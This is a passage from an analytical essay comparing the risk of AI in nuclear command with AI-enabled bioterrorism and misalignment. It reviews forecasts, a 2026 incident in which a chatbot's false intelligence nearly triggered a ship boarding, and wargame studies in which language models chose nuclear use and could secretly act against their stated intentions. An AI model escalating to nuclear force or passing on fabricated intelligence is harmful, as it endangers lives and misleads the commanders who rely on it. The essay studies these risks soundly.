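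This result is weak evidence for either side. The weapons category combines nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber dangers. It also covers people using AI to cause harm, whereas an officer who trusts a false warning intends none. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the two averages come from different sets of experts. Axios summarised the result as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", but financial losses of more than $100 billion would have counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

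In a survey supported by the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Security and Technology asked separate questions about nuclear command and biology. Half of the respondents found integrating AI into nuclear command concerning, and 21 percent viewed it positively. In biology, 64 percent were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen the dangers of dual-use research. The two questions were worded differently, so the higher figure for biology does not establish that respondents considered it the greater risk.

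A 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament allows a better comparison because its 169 forecasters used the same threshold for nuclear war and AI, the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Nuclear specialists put the nuclear risk at 1 percent by 2030 and 8 percent by 2100. AI specialists put the AI risk lower by 2030, at 0.35 percent, but higher by 2100, at 12 percent. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, rated nuclear war the greater risk by both dates. However, the nuclear figures cover war from any cause, and the forecasts predate ChatGPT.

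Military AI ranks fairly high as an expected cause of smaller disasters. The institute's 2026 panel considered events that kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. Forecasters most often expected these to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Deliberate weaponisation of AI by people ranked lower. This ranking supports concern about accidents in military systems, though forecasts of events that kill 50 people are a poor guide to the risk of nuclear war.

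### How funders choose

Effective altruists, who try to work out where money or effort will do the most good, usually compare problems by scale (how much harm a problem could do), neglectedness (how little others are already spending on it) and tractability (how much progress extra work would produce). Longtermists among them also give great weight to future generations, which extinction would prevent from existing. This increases the scale they assign to misalignment and engineered pandemics relative to a war that most of humanity would survive.

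The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has for years ranked advanced AI first on its list of pressing problems, ahead of pandemics and nuclear war. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has large programmes on AI and biosecurity but no comparable one on nuclear weapons, though it has funded nuclear work, including the main forecasting study of nuclear risk. Longview Philanthropy has run a dedicated fund for nuclear weapons policy. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has published research on both nuclear risk and military AI.

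The nuclear-first side's best argument with these funders is that the field is neglected. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of its largest private donors, decided in 2021 to leave, so an additional grant might now achieve more. Rautenbach suggests funding wargames, influential think tanks and work on confidence-building measures.

The evidence on tractability is mixed. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, asked nuclear specialists about a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly assess AI in nuclear command and suspend its high-risk uses. The median specialist gave the policy a 20 percent chance, or 30 percent if a non-profit had $500 million to pursue it. But when the specialists ranked policies for funding, more of them put a crisis communications network or fail-safe reviews in their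 top three than the AI policy.

Biological safeguards look more promising. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be 1.25 percent. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their models closed and resistant to misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Funders can reasonably prefer a problem with such specific remedies, even if they think nuclear war is about as likely.

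### The argument that leaders will not delegate

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, argues that governments will not hand the launch decision to a machine. Training data is scarce, and opponents could manipulate a model's inputs. Leaders also jealously guard their most important decision. An elected leader who proposed to give it up would face public outrage, and China's system reserves it for the chairman of the Central Military Commission. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

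The commentary also argues that armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear war, because nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen in advance, while conventional campaigns involve thousands of moving targets and repeated strikes.

This argument is persuasive about deliberate delegation in normal times, but weaker as a reply to the Future of Life Institute, whose scenario leaves commanders formally in charge. The commentary asserts that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice, but Shanahan worries that they might not recognise the advice as a machine's. Secret nuclear projects also might not appear in procurement notices. With Perimeter, leaders who guarded their control still automated part of the system.

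The commentary's own worries concern what AI does outside nuclear command:

- **Arms racing.** Governments believe that a small lead in AI could become permanent, so each advance by a rival makes them feel less secure.
- **Miscalculation.** Deepfakes and deception can mislead leaders, and nobody can count a rival's AI capabilities as they would count its missiles.
- **Speed.** AI helps hypersonic weapons manoeuvre around sensors, which could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide.

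If the commentary is right, limits on hypersonic weapons would do more good than another promise to keep humans in control. Those who rank nuclear integration first can accept all three mechanisms and add that shorter warning times would push governments to use AI in early warning and decision support. Even so, such a war would be attributable to AI in general, and only partly to its integration into nuclear command.

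### A worked comparison

Forecasts of nuclear war and biological attack can show how much the ranking depends on assumptions. Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters to estimate the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among specialists and 1 percent among superforecasters. The middle half of the specialists' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent.

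A probability *p* over *n* years corresponds to a constant annual rate of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). Over the little more than 20 years remaining, the specialists' 5 percent is about 0.25 percent a year, and the superforecasters' 1 percent is about 0.05 percent a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The increase of 1.2 percentage points a year is a rough estimate of the risk AI adds, and it is nearly five times the specialists' figure for nuclear war from all causes.

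The comparison understates nuclear risk because the nuclear death threshold is 100 times higher. It also overstates AI's part in that risk, because AI would cause only some nuclear wars. Nobody has measured that share. The closest proxy is the expected effect of a policy to assess and limit AI in nuclear command. The median specialist thought this policy would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster thought 7 percent. These figures could overstate AI's share, since such an agreement would itself be a sign of better relations. They could also understate it, since the policy leaves out four nuclear-armed states and permits AI uses that the five governments consider safe.

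If we assume that AI accounts for 20 percent of the risk of nuclear catastrophe, the rate of AI-caused nuclear catastrophe is 0.05 percent a year. At a threshold of 10 million deaths, biological misuse then ranks higher if more than about 4 percent of the epidemics that kill 100,000 people go on to kill 10 million.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a way to check that percentage. It models AI that helps more science graduates make viruses and plan attacks, and estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At most 14 percent of epidemics could then kill 10 million people, because a larger proportion would push the average higher. The true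 proportion could be well below 14 percent, so this check is inconclusive.

The table shows how large AI's share of nuclear risk would have to be for nuclear war to rank above biological misuse. The last column assumes the strong biological safeguards described earlier, with which AI still adds 0.1 points.

| Epidemics killing 100,000 that go on to kill 10 million | AI share needed, specialists' nuclear forecast | AI share needed, superforecasters' nuclear forecast | AI share needed, specialists' forecast with biological safeguards |
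|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 4 in 100 | 19% | 96% | 2% |
| 14 in 100 | 67% | Impossible (over 100%) | 6% |

The case for ranking nuclear command and control first is strongest if few epidemics become enormous or if governments and companies adopt the safeguards. It is weakest under the superforecasters' estimates, partly because superforecasters worry less than specialists about mistakes. Specialists gave a 1.3 percent chance that a country would detonate a nuclear weapon by 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack, while superforecasters gave 0.1 percent. An AI error in early warning would contribute to this kind of event.

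Counting expected deaths instead of events above a threshold can change the answer again. If the chance of AI-caused nuclear war were 0.05 percent a year, the average war would have to kill 24 million people to match GovAI's figure of 12,000 expected deaths a year. A large exchange between the United States and Russia could kill far more. Under the superforecasters' forecast and their 7 percent share, the average war would have to kill about 340 million people to match that figure.

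The time horizon matters most for misalignment. Nuclear specialists in the 2022 tournament put the annual risk of a war that kills a tenth of humanity at about 0.11 to 0.12 percent. If AI causes a fifth of that risk, it contributes about 0.1 percent from mid-2026 to the end of 2030 and 0.6 percent by 2050. The 2026 panel's forecasts for AI catastrophes of the same size by those dates are 0.08 percent and 1 percent if AI progress is slow, so AI-caused nuclear war is slightly more likely than these catastrophes by 2030 but less likely by 2050. If progress is rapid, the forecasts are 1 percent and 5 percent, and AI-caused nuclear war is much less likely by both dates.

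The slow scenario, which treats AI as only a capable assistant, already looks out of date. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 92 percent of those who answered the cybersecurity questions judged that AI agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own.

The panel's AI figures, however, cover more than misalignment and could include a nuclear war that AI helped to start. The same is true of an estimate by a forecaster at Samotsvety (2024), a group known for its record in prediction contests. The forecaster put the chance of a million deaths due to AI at 70 percent if superintelligence arrived within ten years, but that figure included AI-powered wars along with misuse and takeover. Moving any of these wars to the nuclear category would raise the nuclear estimate and lower what remains for misalignment.

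## The evidence on human control, escalation and retaliatory forces

AI adds little to the risk of nuclear war if officers reliably catch its errors, if language models give sober advice and if missiles and submarines stay hidden. Researchers have some evidence on each of these conditions, but almost none of it comes from inside nuclear command.

### Human checks on AI output

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim had come from a chatbot. CNN revealed the episode in September (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

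*AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an account of CNN's story in the trade magazine The Maritime Executive, describes how the error spread. An analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public material and misidentified the cargo. The analyst missed the mistake, used AI again to format the answer as a standard report, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated it like any other report. Boarding teams were getting ready and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered where its contents came from and halted the operation.

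One of CNN's four sources said the report "almost started a war", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. That is one person's judgement, and although boarding the ship would probably have caused a diplomatic crisis, a war would have required further decisions in Washington and Beijing. CNN could not find out what the cargo was. It is also unclear who caught the error. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst who used the chatbot at Special Operations Command Pacific, while The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst with discovering AI's role. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how its role was discovered.

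The incident happened outside NC3, since it involved no missile warning or nuclear order, but it is an example of the indirect influence that worries Shanahan. People were in the loop throughout, and the error still got from a chat window to aircraft in flight. A person stopped it, but that took time, and a president with 15 minutes to decide may not have enough time to catch a similar error. CNN's sources said that such errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

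An analyst could also have misread the manifest without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

Experiments on automation bias support the same conclusion. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed roughly two in five of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it noticed nearly all of the same problems. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, most students followed it even though reliable gauges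 contradicted it.

Students are a poor stand-in for warning officers, but trained crews make similar mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system in Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had little time to decide, accepted the system's classification and fired, killing both airmen.

Experience with AI, including through training, might reduce over-reliance on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Over-reliance was greatest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with more. However, general experience with AI would not give an officer practice with real nuclear attacks.

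People can also cope badly with too much information, even when it is accurate. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and amplify their existing blind spots. Keeping a human in the loop does not protect against this, because these effects impair the human's own judgment.

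All of this assumes that governments want a person to decide, but a government might prefer automation if it made its nuclear threats more credible. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) presented British members of parliament and members of the public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid. Such a threat is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. When Russia automated the threat in the scenario, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

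Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation, but an aggressor could also use automation to stop others from defending a victim. The experiment measured reactions to a hypothetical threat, and real leaders might suspect a bluff because nobody outside Russia could inspect the system. Even so, the experiment weakens the argument that leaders will never delegate control, since doing so could give them an advantage.

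The evidence supports keeping a human in the loop but not relying on that alone. People catch some machine errors and miss others, and they do better with independent information and time to use it. An experiment with serving warning officers could come close to settling whether AI makes their judgments worse. Researchers would give them realistic displays, the time limits they face on duty, and a mixture of false alarms and simulated attacks. Some officers would use AI and others would use existing software. If the officers with AI passed on no more false alarms and dismissed no more simulated attacks than the others, the case for AI in early warning would be much stronger.

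### Language models in simulated crises

The first studies of language models in wargames found worrying behaviour. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how models and national security experts handled a crisis between the United States and China. The scenario had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices. Both studies used models that are now obsolete.

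In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

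Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats seldom worked, with opponents de-escalating after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose full strategic war, and it did so once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because of random accidents in the simulation, which sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. Payne's figures for strategic war include these accidents, so those for tactical use may include some as well.

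Much of the press coverage concerned a figure of 95 percent, but sources used it for different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for nuclear signalling, meaning threats and alerts. OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), an AI-generated summary, uses it for the deployment of nuclear weapons. Payne's paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, and that at least one side used tactical weapons in 20 of the 21. The exception for tactical use was apparently a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond signals. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) is therefore accurate in saying that tactical weapons were used in nearly all simulations. The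 rate of all-out nuclear war was much lower than 95 percent.

A newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had much less alarming results. It tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers are from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that tests models. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

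The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each model each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent), although some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines.

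Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne counted games, which lasted just under 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2 percent of its decisions would do so at least once in about 27 percent of games of that length, if each decision were independent. That is still far below 64 percent, so the rest of the gap must come from other differences.

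GPT-5.2 helps to identify them because it was tested in both studies and in a third. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked models to advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A nuclear strike would guarantee victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---:|
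| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options in a single crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country against an opponent that responds | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make the final move against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of answers |

The same model ranged from almost never escalating to almost always escalating. Payne's games have a winner and a loser, an opponent that exploits restraint, and leaders whom the prompts describe as tolerant of risk. When a game has a deadline, a losing model gains nothing by waiting. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. High-stakes wording alone seems to have less effect. When Jensen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that the state's survival was at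 stake and that a strategic strike was possible, its rate of nuclear threats and use rose by only 4 percentage points.

Some models also respond to details that should be irrelevant, such as language. In Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs when its side was already winning.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that in other simulations nuclear first use tended to come when conventional defeat looked imminent, and usually stayed limited. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two AI-led nuclear powers. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they say that nobody yet knows the source of the escalation, which could be the training data, the instructions or the rules of the game.

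None of these studies tested a system that a military uses. Payne had general-purpose models play heads of state, a job he says no one proposes to give them. Jensen and colleagues tested models without the instructions, documents and software tools that a working system would have, and warn that such a system could behave differently. They also had no human answers for comparison, so an 8 percent rate of nuclear options could be higher or lower than an expert's.

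Language models can recommend nuclear escalation, but the evidence does not establish that they have a fixed tendency to do so. Inconsistent answers may be the greater problem for a planning staff, because an officer who asks only once and is advised to threaten nuclear force cannot tell that asking again might produce different advice.

To find out whether AI decision support raises the risk of war, researchers would have to test the actual tool that a command plans to use, with the officers who would use it. Some teams would have the tool and others only human staff. Researchers would then check whether the teams with the tool make more violent final recommendations to a leader, since a bad suggestion that officers discard does no harm.

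### Finding missiles and submarines

AI could also make nuclear war more likely, even without giving anyone bad advice, by exposing the weapons a state needs for retaliation. Many of these weapons survive because they are hard to find. Trucks move missiles between tunnels, forests and roads, and submarines carry them underwater.

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect it among thousands of other vehicles, track it as it moves, and hit it before it moves again. AI is well suited to detection because software can search satellite images and sonar recordings much faster than analysts can. It could also help with tracking by combining brief sightings from different sensors and predicting where a launcher will go next.

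AI cannot make a ballistic missile fly faster, so a mobile launcher can still move while the missile is in flight. A launcher that drives off at 50 kilometres an hour just after an attacker fires could be anywhere within an area of about 490 square kilometres 15 minutes later. Roads narrow the search. Drones or aircraft already overhead could strike sooner, but they would have to survive in the defender's airspace.

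The attacker also has to hit almost everything at nearly the same time, because the first explosions would warn the remaining crews. If a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is 92 percent. Even at 99 percent per launcher, it is about 40 percent. In practice, the outcomes would be linked, because one successful deception could save many launchers and one security breach could expose them all.

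A few surviving launchers are enough to deter most attacks, since a single warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city and one submarine can carry many warheads. A leader who started a war with a 60 percent chance of destroying every enemy launcher would be accepting a 40 percent chance of losing at least one city.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming harder to hide, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They argue that more accurate weapons have made hardened silos vulnerable, and that better sensors are making mobile forces vulnerable too. Their main example, North Korea, favours their argument because it has a small arsenal, few roads and weak air defences. Russia and China have far more territory and more weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz note that China's arsenal is on course to grow from roughly 600 warheads to about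 1,500 by 2035, which would make it much harder to destroy in a single strike.

The historical evidence on whether retaliatory forces are easy to find is mixed. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, argues that American intelligence became much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than outsiders realised, long before modern AI. Yet in the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Some of the targets they hit may have been decoys or ordinary trucks. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but so have decoys, and an opponent can now also try to deceive an AI system trained on pictures of launchers. The potential for deception is the main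 reason Geist doubts that AI will make forces easy to find.

Submarines are even harder to find. Light and most radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound to detect them over long distances. Sound bends as temperature, salinity and pressure change, which leaves zones that little of it reaches. Modern submarines are also so quiet that the noise of waves, shipping and marine life can mask them. AI can pick out fainter signals from this noise, but not sounds that never reach the sensor. Owen Cote argued in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* (2019) that American success against Soviet submarines depended on noisy targets and favourable geography, advantages that China and Russia lack against American submarines.

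Cheap underwater drones could change this by placing sensors much closer to their targets. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that the oceans were at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s. If they are right, the danger is serious but not near-term. Some countries would also be more exposed than others. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and normally has one on patrol, so an opponent that could follow that one boat would threaten its whole deployed force.

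A state may act on the fear that its nuclear forces are vulnerable well before they actually are. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn made this point in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a RAND study based on workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. The participants disagreed about what AI would be able to do, but a government that believed, rightly or wrongly, that its forces were exposed could prepare to launch on warning or give local commanders authority to fire. Those steps raise the risk of an accidental war even if the opponent could never have carried out a successful first strike.

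Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly conclude in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI is unlikely to give any country a reliable way to disarm a major nuclear power soon, because physics and countermeasures both favour the defender. But they worry about how governments will react while unsure of this.

On present evidence, the large nuclear powers' retaliatory forces are safe from a disarming strike for the next several years, and small arsenals are less secure. A navy could test this by trying to follow its own missile submarines for months while their crews tried everything to escape, and an army could do the same with mobile launchers. The test should measure how often the searchers could have struck the whole force at once, which is much harder than finding one submarine or launcher. Any state that ran such a test would keep the result secret, so its rivals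 would still have to guess.
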